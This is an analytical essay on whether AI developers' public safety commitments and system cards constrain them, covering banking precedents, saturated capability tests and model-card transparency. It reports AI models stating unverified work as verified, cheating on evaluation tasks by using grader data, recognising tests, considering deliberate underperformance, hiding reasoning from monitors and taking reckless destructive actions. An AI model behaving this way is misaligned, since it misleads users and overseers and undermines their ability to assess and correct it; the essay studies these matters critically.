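Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that a gap between what a company says and what it does isn't necessarily bad. (CSR, or corporate social responsibility, refers to companies' voluntary social and environmental programmes.) In their view, communication helps to bring about what it describes, so a company may improve because it talks about ideals it doesn't yet meet. Some practitioners agree. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*. But people who make such statements for a living may overrate their effect.

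The political theorist Jon Elster used the phrase "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" for the way public talk could constrain even insincere speakers. He was writing about political assemblies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his argument, a speaker can't argue openly from self-interest in front of an audience, so he appeals to some general principle, sincerely or not. He will then look like an opportunist if he drops the principle when it stops suiting him. He may even come to believe in it, because repeatedly saying things one doesn't believe is uncomfortable.

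An AI developer that tests its models partly to head off regulation will still say that it tests them for public safety. It can't then easily announce that it is stopping because the tests cost too much, and has to find a reason that fits its stated principle. Something like this happened in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and defended the decision mainly by arguing that the new policy would reduce risk better. The need for consistency influenced how Anthropic explained the change but didn't prevent the change.

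Some evidence counts against Elster's first step. Daniel Naurin studied industry lobbyists in the European Union and found that they already appealed to the common good in private, and that going public, if anything, made them refer more to their own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious challenge to Elster but warns against generalising from it. I expect safety documents to differ, though, because everyone knows whom a lobbyist represents, while a developer's safety policy is supposed to protect the public.

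Publicity can also make people worse at thinking. James Madison believed that if the delegates who wrote the American constitution had committed themselves in public, they would have felt bound to keep their positions even after hearing better arguments. Karnofsky's complaint about the "sacred cow" is similar. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that central bankers' expert advisers, who have careers to consider, were less likely to voice dissent when their discussions would become public. A safety team that writes its risk assessment for publication might be under similar pressure.

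Ambitious talk can also alienate a company's own staff. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article with no new data, describes how staff notice the ambitious language and begin to scrutinise it. If managers keep repeating it while practice stays the same, tension grows and people disengage. Staff who have stopped believing a policy are unlikely to hold anyone to it.

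### The banks that signed the Equator Principles

The best-documented case of companies being constrained by their own public statements is in banking. The Equator Principles, introduced in 2003, are voluntary rules for managing environmental and social risks in project finance, which is lending for large projects such as dams and pipelines. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) used interviews and public documents to follow what banks and campaigners said about the principles up to 2010.

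At first the banks talked mostly about how many of them had joined and why it was good for business. Campaigners replied that joining took little more than a press release, and some bankers privately agreed. One had met a signatory that was surprised to hear it needed to train its project finance staff about the environment. Interviewees also described ways to avoid the rules, such as relabelling a project as corporate finance or inventing a risk grade of B+ to keep it out of the strictest category, A.

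From about 2007 the banks began to discuss training, reporting and putting the principles into practice, which their critics had been demanding. Haack and colleagues call this "moral entrapment", and suggest that it leads to a "creeping commitment". Part of the pressure came from inside the banks, where some of the employees assigned to apply the principles took up the campaigners' demands. The most telling evidence is that banks that had refused to sign said they were afraid the principles "may get out of control", which suggests they did not see signing as an empty gesture.

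The study mostly shows a change in what banks said. It has no direct evidence that any particular bank closed the gap between its words and its lending, and Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the criticism caused the change. Many of the new statements were promises that left unclear how the banks would keep them. Moderate campaigners became less critical, and some praised the better banks, but this could also have happened if the promises had satisfied the critics and so delayed real change.

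*The Economic Consequences of Firms’ Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, examines how the banks' lending changed. Four of the largest American banks adopted the principles at different times between June 2003 and December 2006, so the researchers could compare their ordinary commercial loans, before and after, with loans from banks that adopted later or never. After adoption, the contracts contained more environmental covenants, which oblige a borrower to disclose problems, submit to audits or clean up pollution. Loans with these covenants were more likely to end in renegotiation or termination, which shows that lenders enforced them. The borrowers' environmental performance improved, and they paid lower interest margins.

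So a standard that critics had called a fig leaf did have practical effects. But although the banks had made the public promise, the effects came through contracts that bound the borrowers, who could lose their loans. The timing also fits poorly with the theory of entrapment, because the loans in the main comparison date from 2001 to 2007, mostly before the banks started to sound like their critics. The new expertise and standard contract terms that came with adoption may have mattered more than years of moral pressure, though the two studies looked at different kinds of lending.

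Amiram and colleagues also cite research showing that investors often discount nonbinding environmental initiatives, and that voluntary pledges to cut carbon emissions have frequently had little effect, especially among heavy emitters. A safety framework looks more like one of those pledges than like a loan, because nobody can demand repayment if a developer weakens it.

### A change that someone would have to explain

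Anthropic's experience is a small example of the effect of public display. When it turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it published a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed the safeguards met its standard. They include classifiers, which are extra programs that screen for requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate work, so customers complain and ask for exemptions. They also have to run cheaply and smoothly inside the product.

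Karnofsky, who worked on the report, writes that since then, when people have discussed an exemption or a change to how the classifiers work, someone has often pointed out that the next update would have to explain it.

Suppose a team wants to exempt a large customer. Because of the report, someone has to write down a reason that will look acceptable to the board and to outsiders who remember the previous version. Otherwise, a few people could settle the matter among themselves. If the customer is, say, a vaccine laboratory with good controls of its own, the exemption is easy to explain and goes ahead. If the only reason is that the customer spends a lot of money, somebody will probably look for another solution. John Stuart Mill made the same point about voters in 1861, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He thought that merely having to account for their conduct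 gave people a powerful reason to act in ways they could decently defend.

This can work even if hardly anyone outside reads the report, as long as staff think that someone might. But Karnofsky doesn't describe an exemption that Anthropic refused for this reason, and he is defending a policy that he rewrote. Having to explain a change also does little to prevent it when the company has a respectable argument for it. In the same month that it turned on the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand, and it explained that publicly too.

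Karnofsky thinks the old policy influenced the company mostly because everyone there knew that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. Defending a model against jailbreaks took work from many departments, each with its own priorities, and from partners that offered the model on other platforms. A public goal made it harder for any of them to treat the work as somebody else's problem. If he is right, much of the benefit of a document addressed to outsiders comes from its effect on staff.

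### Who responds

Recruits are one audience that takes safety claims seriously. The State of AI, a news site, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned that September, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). He still considered Anthropic's safety work sincere, but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Without its reputation for safety, Anthropic might never have hired him, and his resignation would have been less newsworthy. One resignation doesn't show how staff generally respond, but it shows how a public claim can attract the people best placed to embarrass the company later.

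The evidence on customers is thin. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a page for investors, lists Anthropic's steady publication of safety research among the things that attract regulated industries, though it puts coding ability first. The page shows how InterCapital promotes Anthropic to investors, but not whether a bank or hospital has ever changed suppliers because of a system card.

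Legislators have responded to a limited extent. Karnofsky observes that a requirement to have a safety policy is a substantial part of the most promising laws that have passed or come close. But he doesn't think any legislature has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care a lot about whether a precaution would slow the industry, and find it much easier to require what companies already do. Voluntary practice can therefore become law, but the companies will have largely decided how demanding that law is. Legislators also have reason to ask who benefits, because, as Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the big American developers are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

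The general public doesn't seem reassured. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from that September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Neither question was about safety documents, which most respondents have presumably never seen. Still, the answers make it hard to argue that publishing these documents has reduced public concern.

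### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors when it filed the registration statement for its share sale on 26 October 2026. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

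The State of AI argues that the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus differ in kind from the company's earlier ones. The earlier warnings carried little risk for Anthropic and even helped it commercially by setting it apart as the careful company, whereas a prospectus carries legal liability. But that liability exists to protect people who buy the shares, and a company is more likely to get into trouble for leaving out a danger than for listing too many. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

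The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mostly describe who controls the company, though they also mention a "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Neither the stated commitment nor these governance rules bind the company to any particular safeguard.

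Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. In his reading, the company will accept embedded evaluators but will take the other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. He also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

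Journalists found the warnings extreme and Mowshowitz found them muted, probably because they made different comparisons. The warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild beside what Anthropic's leaders have written elsewhere. Elster's argument implies that a company will suffer for telling two audiences different things, but only if someone reads both versions, as Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, did here.

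Investors have shown little sign of caring either way. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its six-week delay, which suggests that a modest precaution didn't frighten them. But a single day's share price is weak evidence, and a longer delay could have had a different effect.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers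 to people who want AI to develop faster. In *AISN #86* (2026), the organisers counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November.

The signers singled out Anthropic, which had ranked first in the AI Safety Index four months earlier. The share sale made it an obvious target, but it had also said more than most developers about the dangers of AI and had made a promise that it later withdrew, so critics could quote its own words against it. This is roughly what the theory of binding display predicts.

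The result is less clearly good for safety. An executive at another company could reasonably conclude that promising little is better. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2019) observe that people now take all sorts of inconsistencies as signs of hypocrisy, whether in official statements or in unofficial remarks and graphs. If critics punish every gap between aspiration and practice, companies have less reason to state an aspiration. Haack and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the banks, suggesting that it might help to tolerate some failure at first, because strict entry requirements could have kept most banks out. I think that advice is riskier for AI, where a company could do serious harm before it fully lived up to its commitment.

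### What embarrassment needs

A company will be embarrassed only if someone knows what it promised and can find out what it did. Outside observers, including the Midas Project, Williams and Freund, and the Future of Life Institute, follow the text of safety frameworks, so a leading developer can't expect to loosen its framework without anyone noticing.

Far fewer people can check the work behind the documents than can read them. If Anthropic granted an unwise exemption from its classifiers and left it out of the next update, probably only its own staff would know. An outside reviewer might find out, but Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

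Companies' commitments are also hard to compare. The banks had all signed the same ten principles, and a campaign group, BankTrack, monitored them, but some banks still invented their own risk grades. AI developers that have frameworks each write their own thresholds, and other developers have no framework. Critics therefore find it easier to show that a company has weakened its own promise than that it has fallen behind a common standard, so the companies that promised most face the most pressure.

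In July 2026 the AI researcher David Rein remarked that long safety reports are a norm worth keeping. Hobsbawm's point about repetition gives one reason to agree, because once people expect a report with every major model, anyone can notice when one is missing. It takes much more knowledge to notice that the tests in a published report have stopped measuring anything useful. A company that cared only about its reputation would therefore feel more pressure to keep publishing than to keep its tests up to date.

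## Do dangerous-capability tests still show whether a model is safe to release?

Most dangerous-capability tests can reassure a developer only when the model fails them, and by early 2026 Anthropic's newest models were passing most of its automated ones. Anthropic has been fairly frank in its system cards about which of its tests have stopped working.

### How failing a test rules out a danger

A developer can't safely test whether a model could start a pandemic, but it can set an easier task that any model capable of starting one could also do. A model that fails the easier task can't do the dangerous one, just as a person who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. Passing doesn't show that the model can do the dangerous task.

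Anthropic calls such tests "rule-out" evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released that February. When a model passes one, Anthropic concludes only that the test can no longer rule out the dangerous ability. A "rule-in" evaluation is harder, and a model that does well on it probably has the ability. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 99 of those 100 would pass a certain test. The other 900 are still fairly weak, and only 180 of them pass. Of the 721 models that fail, one is dangerous, so a failure cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.14%. Of the 279 that pass, 99 are dangerous, so a pass raises the chance to about 35%, which would give a developer good reason to add safeguards.

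If models improve generally, so that 855 of the 900 harmless ones also pass, then 99 of the 954 models that pass are dangerous, or 10.4%. The developer started with a 10% chance that its model was dangerous, so it has learned almost nothing from the test. Developers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

The reasoning also depends on dangerous models passing the tests. If half of them failed, because testers used them badly or the models held back, a failing model in the first case would still have a 6.5% chance of being dangerous.

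### AI research: from tests to staff opinion

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its policy set one threshold at the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic tested for this with short tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, and estimated how long an expert would need to get each result. In one task, a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental setup. The model met most of the targets, though it missed a few, including one for writing a compiler. Anthropic wrote that the tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" the threshold.

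Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey in which 16 technical staff judged whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic followed up with the last five because several of them had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

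Clearing up misunderstandings is reasonable, but Anthropic describes no similar conversation with the other eleven, who could have misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. The group was also small, and all its members worked for the company deciding whether to release the model. METR pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's judgement of the model's ability, and therefore of its risk, rested mainly on the survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model with ASL-3 protections but thought that "the system for that has broken down" and that every other developer's system was worse.

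Anthropic repeated the survey for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of being able to do so within three months. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had in February, but this time it didn't hold any.

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic also had to judge whether AI was doubling the pace of AI progress. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single score and tracked how fast the score rose. This is another rule-out test, because if progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. But progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where one divides the timeline. The score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks, like the tests they replaced, were too easy for the new model.

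Since the measure couldn't rule out the danger, Anthropic had to explain the acceleration. It interviewed the people involved, who attributed the gains to human research, but Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". It gave other reasons, including that researchers who get more done don't speed up progress by the same amount, because they also need computing power to try out their ideas. The most important reason was the company's own experience of using the model, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers. This may well have been true, but outsiders could do little to check it.

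Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives readers more evidence. (The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use.) Anthropic looked at 886 cases in which its staff made everyday use of a nearly final version. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case it told a user that it had verified a revenue report "end-to-end", but the report failed as soon as the user ran it.

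This is better evidence than a survey because the work was real. But a model could greatly speed up research even if it makes mistakes that no competent researcher would. Anthropic says its internal measurements of this speedup show no sustained doubling, but it has not published them. METR also tested the model and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's.

### Biology: trials with people

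By February 2026 Anthropic's automated tests for the more serious biological threshold were also largely saturated. The company turned to expert testers and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. In one trial, 20 biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to devise new biological procedures. Those with a model scored about twice as high as the others, but the graders generally did not judge any single plan both highly creative and likely to succeed.

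In another trial, biologists write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders check it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning. In the Opus 4.6 card it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model would have to help people considerably more to trigger the warning. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6. But two months later, users of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have triggered the warning under the old threshold.

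Anthropic said the stricter figure better represents what happens when someone tries a protocol in a laboratory. That is fair, because a protocol with four fatal mistakes doesn't work, but a capable team might fix some of them. A company that moves a warning threshold shortly before one of its models reaches it should also expect people to be suspicious. The results are noisy, too. People using Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than people using the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because they had four days instead of three.

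The most worrying result came from an exercise in June, in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. All six pairs used Mythos 5, and two of the three non-specialist pairs beat every specialist pair. The graders estimated that such work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

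Six pairs is a very small sample, and none worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate. Anthropic still took the exercise seriously. It concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold for helping create new kinds of biological and chemical weapons but had not crossed it, mainly because the model was poor at original ideas and at judging which plans would work. Anthropic called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

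Unlike the saturated tests, these trials can still produce unexpected results. But they take much longer to run, and it is harder to decide in advance what should count as a pass. Anthropic also can't test whether the designs work by building them.

### Cybersecurity: harder tests that soon wore out

Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking puzzles. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the puzzles Anthropic used when the model had 30 attempts at each, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. Anthropic had already written in February that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". It began to put more weight on tests with real software, and found that Mythos Preview could discover previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

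Outside testers provided another kind of test, in which the model has to break into a simulated network step by step. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company, which would take an expert more than ten hours. It could not complete another test, which simulated the systems that run physical equipment. That failure is some evidence of a limit, though the testers expected the model to do better with a larger budget.

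In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results on a much harder company network. The institute had hardened this network and not deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded against it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

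So people can build harder tests, and this one clearly separated an older model from its successors. A pass is also more informative, because breaking into a hardened network is much closer to the attacks people fear than solving a puzzle is. The institute said its result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities. OpenAI (2026) had already announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level when it released the model that September. For Astra, then, the question was whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, since the company was no longer trying to rule out the danger.

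But if later models also beat the network every time, testers can't use it to rule out the same ability in them. Other new tests have quickly become too easy as well. In June, Anthropic reported results on ExploitBench, which tests skill at exploiting software flaws. When Astra launched, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* already reported a score of 100%.

### Tests that Anthropic kept reporting

The AI research tasks are the clearest candidate for a practice that has continued after losing its purpose. Anthropic wrote in February that it was reporting them "for completeness" and would probably discontinue them. In April it published a table of results and noted that they were "not used for the RSP determination". In June it wrote that its judgement didn't rely on them, but it still reported them.

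The automated virology tests are a second candidate. Anthropic used the same three in February, April and June. On a test of virology questions with images, expert humans average 22%, while Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Mythos Preview 57%. On another, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, although Mythos Preview had reached 0.81. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not really lost ability, but had given shorter answers and skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards. Anthropic is probably right, but if a score above the threshold can't rule out the danger and a score below it is also discounted, the threshold now has little effect on the conclusion, whatever else the tests contribute.

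Anthropic has dropped other tests, though. By April it no longer reported research tasks that have a maximum score, because recent models all did about equally well on them. It also removed creative biology questions after expert testing replaced them, and a group of computational tasks because it found problems with their instructions and scoring. By Hobsbawm's criterion, this willingness to accept substitutes suggests that the testing is a technical routine.

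The remaining research tasks now also let Anthropic compare one model with the next, because they have no maximum score. In June, it cited the steady trend in their scores as one sign that progress wasn't accelerating, which is slightly at odds with its remark that it didn't rely on them. The tasks also exposed cheating, though nobody had designed them to do so. In April, Mythos Preview cheated on two of them in ways that Anthropic hadn't seen on these tasks before. On one, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on them.

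The old tests therefore seem to be less a ceremony than a tool that Anthropic now uses for a lesser purpose. Their results still appear in the card's section on catastrophic risk, often beside the old thresholds. Anthropic states that the results no longer settle anything, but a reader who only skims the tables could easily mistake the tests for a safety check that the model has been through.

### When a model recognises the test

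A test result is also less informative if the model behaves differently because it detects the test. Anthropic reported elevated rates of test awareness in Mythos 5 and its other recent models, and said that Mythos 5 doesn't always mention this awareness in its written reasoning.

A model could deliberately do badly on a dangerous-capability test, and developers could mistake its failure for evidence that it lacks the capability. With tests of good behaviour, the worry is instead that a model behaves well only while it thinks someone is watching. Anthropic runs many dangerous-capability tests on a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Even that version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

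Testers often look for such behaviour by reading the model's reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Both findings are about hidden reasoning in general, but they imply that a model could recognise a test without leaving any sign of it. The institute adds that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

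### METR's review of the "low" rating

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of one risk from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still support "very low". The risk was that a model with access to sensitive systems would act on aims its developers didn't intend and so make a catastrophe more likely.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and the training meant to give the models good aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

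METR did not report that the models had bad aims. But limited capability becomes a weaker reason for reassurance with each new model, and the tests that would show when it no longer holds have mostly saturated. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the published report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outside review can also change what a developer publishes. After its review in May, METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version of its earlier report along the lines the two had discussed.

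### How much confidence the frameworks assume

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that existing safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A threshold protects people only if the company has thought of the right danger and has a test that would reveal it in time. If either condition isn't met, staff can follow the framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

Some of Anthropic's own admissions support them. In February it wrote that it had limited understanding of who might try to build advanced biological weapons and what abilities they would need, partly because it couldn't get access to restricted information. In April it disclosed that, late in its testing of Mythos Preview, it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model. Anthropic is open about its uncertainty in these disclosures, but it still has to decide whether to release the model,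 and a framework built on thresholds turns an uncertain judgement into a yes or a no.

The best reply is that a saturated test may already have led the developer to add safeguards. In the worked example, the first passes raised the chance of danger to 35%, and a sensible developer would have added safeguards then, before the test stopped being informative. Anthropic did roughly this in biology when it turned on its ASL-3 safeguards. It now assumes that each new leading model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, unless there is compelling evidence otherwise. It doesn't matter much that the old virology tests can't rule out the danger if Anthropic already acts as though the danger is there.

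The reply works less well for AI research. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the tests for them to show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic responded in part by writing a report on the risk of sabotage. It also looked for other evidence that the model was below the threshold, and found it in the survey of 16 staff, rather than assuming that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for biology.

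## Do model cards and system cards still inform anyone?

Anthropic makes admissions about its tests in documents hundreds of pages long, and those admissions are useful only to people who find them. A card does its job only if someone acts on it, but researchers have mostly measured whether cards contain the expected information, which is easier to check.

### What developers fill in and what they leave out

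The largest study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now a few model generations old. It examined 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, in October 2022. Fewer than half the models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Just 2% covered environmental impact, mostly in text that model-building software had inserted automatically. The cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better, but fewer than half of them had an evaluation section.

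The evaluation sections also tended to give one result for a whole test set. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards partly to end this practice, so many developers had adopted the format without its most important part. Some had a fair excuse. The site was full of small projects, and someone who shares a model for writing tweets about Indian politics has little reason to study its errors carefully.

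Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a model card increases downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team uploaded the cards in two batches and tracked weekly downloads for three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models for comparison. Downloads rose by 29% in the batch of 16, with a wide margin of error (10.6% to 47.5%). They rose by 2.2% in the batch of 26, no more than for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But the team uploaded the smaller batch only a week later, so its three weeks included Thanksgiving too.

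Downloads are an odd measure of whether a model card informs people, because readers who learn from a card that a model is unsuitable would not download it.

More recent cards look fuller. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) checked 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered evaluation metrics and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. These figures don't establish an improvement since 2022, because the sample was small and the study counted brief mentions, while Liang and colleagues looked for whole sections. The cards were also hard to compare. Across the 100 cards and the documents for five leading models, the study found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

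### Two scores for xAI

Mamirov and colleagues then scored the public documentation of 50 models. Software searched the web for each item on a list, and three language models voted on whether the developer had covered it in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. The whole exercise cost less than $3. The documentation had its biggest gap on deceptive behaviour, where the models together lost about three-quarters of the available points. But a few companies did well, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was among the best at around 80%.

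In the same month, xAI tied for last place, with 14 points out of 100, in a more established ranking, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A third of these concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, and others cover what happens after release, including how people use the model. The web search gave most weight to safety topics, and it covered newer xAI models, while the Index scored Grok 3. A company can therefore write at length about refusals and jailbreaks and still disclose very little about what it built or how people use it.

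The average score in the Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025. It fell partly because the researchers replaced many indicators, made some of the others stricter and added companies that scored badly. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. Among the six companies that the Index has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

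Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report for the Index, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024, but the researchers had to compile the 2025 one themselves.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results for capabilities and risks, but rarely give enough detail about how they ran the tests for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has seen the answers will score too well.

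The five large American developers in the Index, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Meyer and Rowan might have predicted this of companies that care mainly about looking proper. But IBM scored 95, and the companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than the rest. A plausible reason is that corporate customers ask questions before they sign a contract, so disclosure in that market still serves something like its original purpose.

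The Index is already dated as a guide to system cards. It scored models such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies have since published much longer documents. A newer review covers a narrower subject, what providers disclose about the effects of their models after release. It draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 providers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) calls progress "uneven" and warns that providers increasingly share such information in private. System cards can't fill that gap because companies write them before most people have used the models.

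### From eight pages to 319

Anthropic's model cards became about forty times as long between June 2024 and June 2026, though this comparison exaggerates the growth a little because the 2024 document supplemented an earlier card for the Claude 3 models. That document, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, has eight pages, including two of references and one about safety. The card for Claude 4 in 2025 had 124 pages (Samadi, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, 2026). The card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200 (Workroom Productions, *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?*, 2026), and the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June had 319 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

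The other developers' documents have grown less. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns cards into collectable trading cards, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. The site's creators collected 22 cards and found that the system cards among them averaged about 30,700 words, which would take most people two hours to read. Anthropic's were the longest on average, according to *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026). Google divides the material among several documents, which for Gemini 3 Pro were a short model card, a report on severe risks and a supplement on methods. Samadi thinks this can be clearer than one long report, but worries that most people will see only the short card, which can't support its conclusion that the model reached none of Google's critical capability levels.

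One way to judge whether a longer card is thorough or just for display is by what readers learn from the extra pages. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for help with weapons, hacking and autonomous work, and that the model "did not exceed our safety thresholds". It gave neither the thresholds nor the scores, so readers could not check the claim. The Fable 5 card gives the number of biologists in each trial, the scores for their plans and the reasons Anthropic found the judgement close. Some of the extra length also comes from new subjects. The Mythos Preview card includes a psychologist's analysis of the model and an account of how it responds to an irritating, repetitive prompt.

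Much of the added material is also unflattering. In the summary of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal while aware that it shouldn't. A company that only wanted a long, impressive document could have filled it with safer material.

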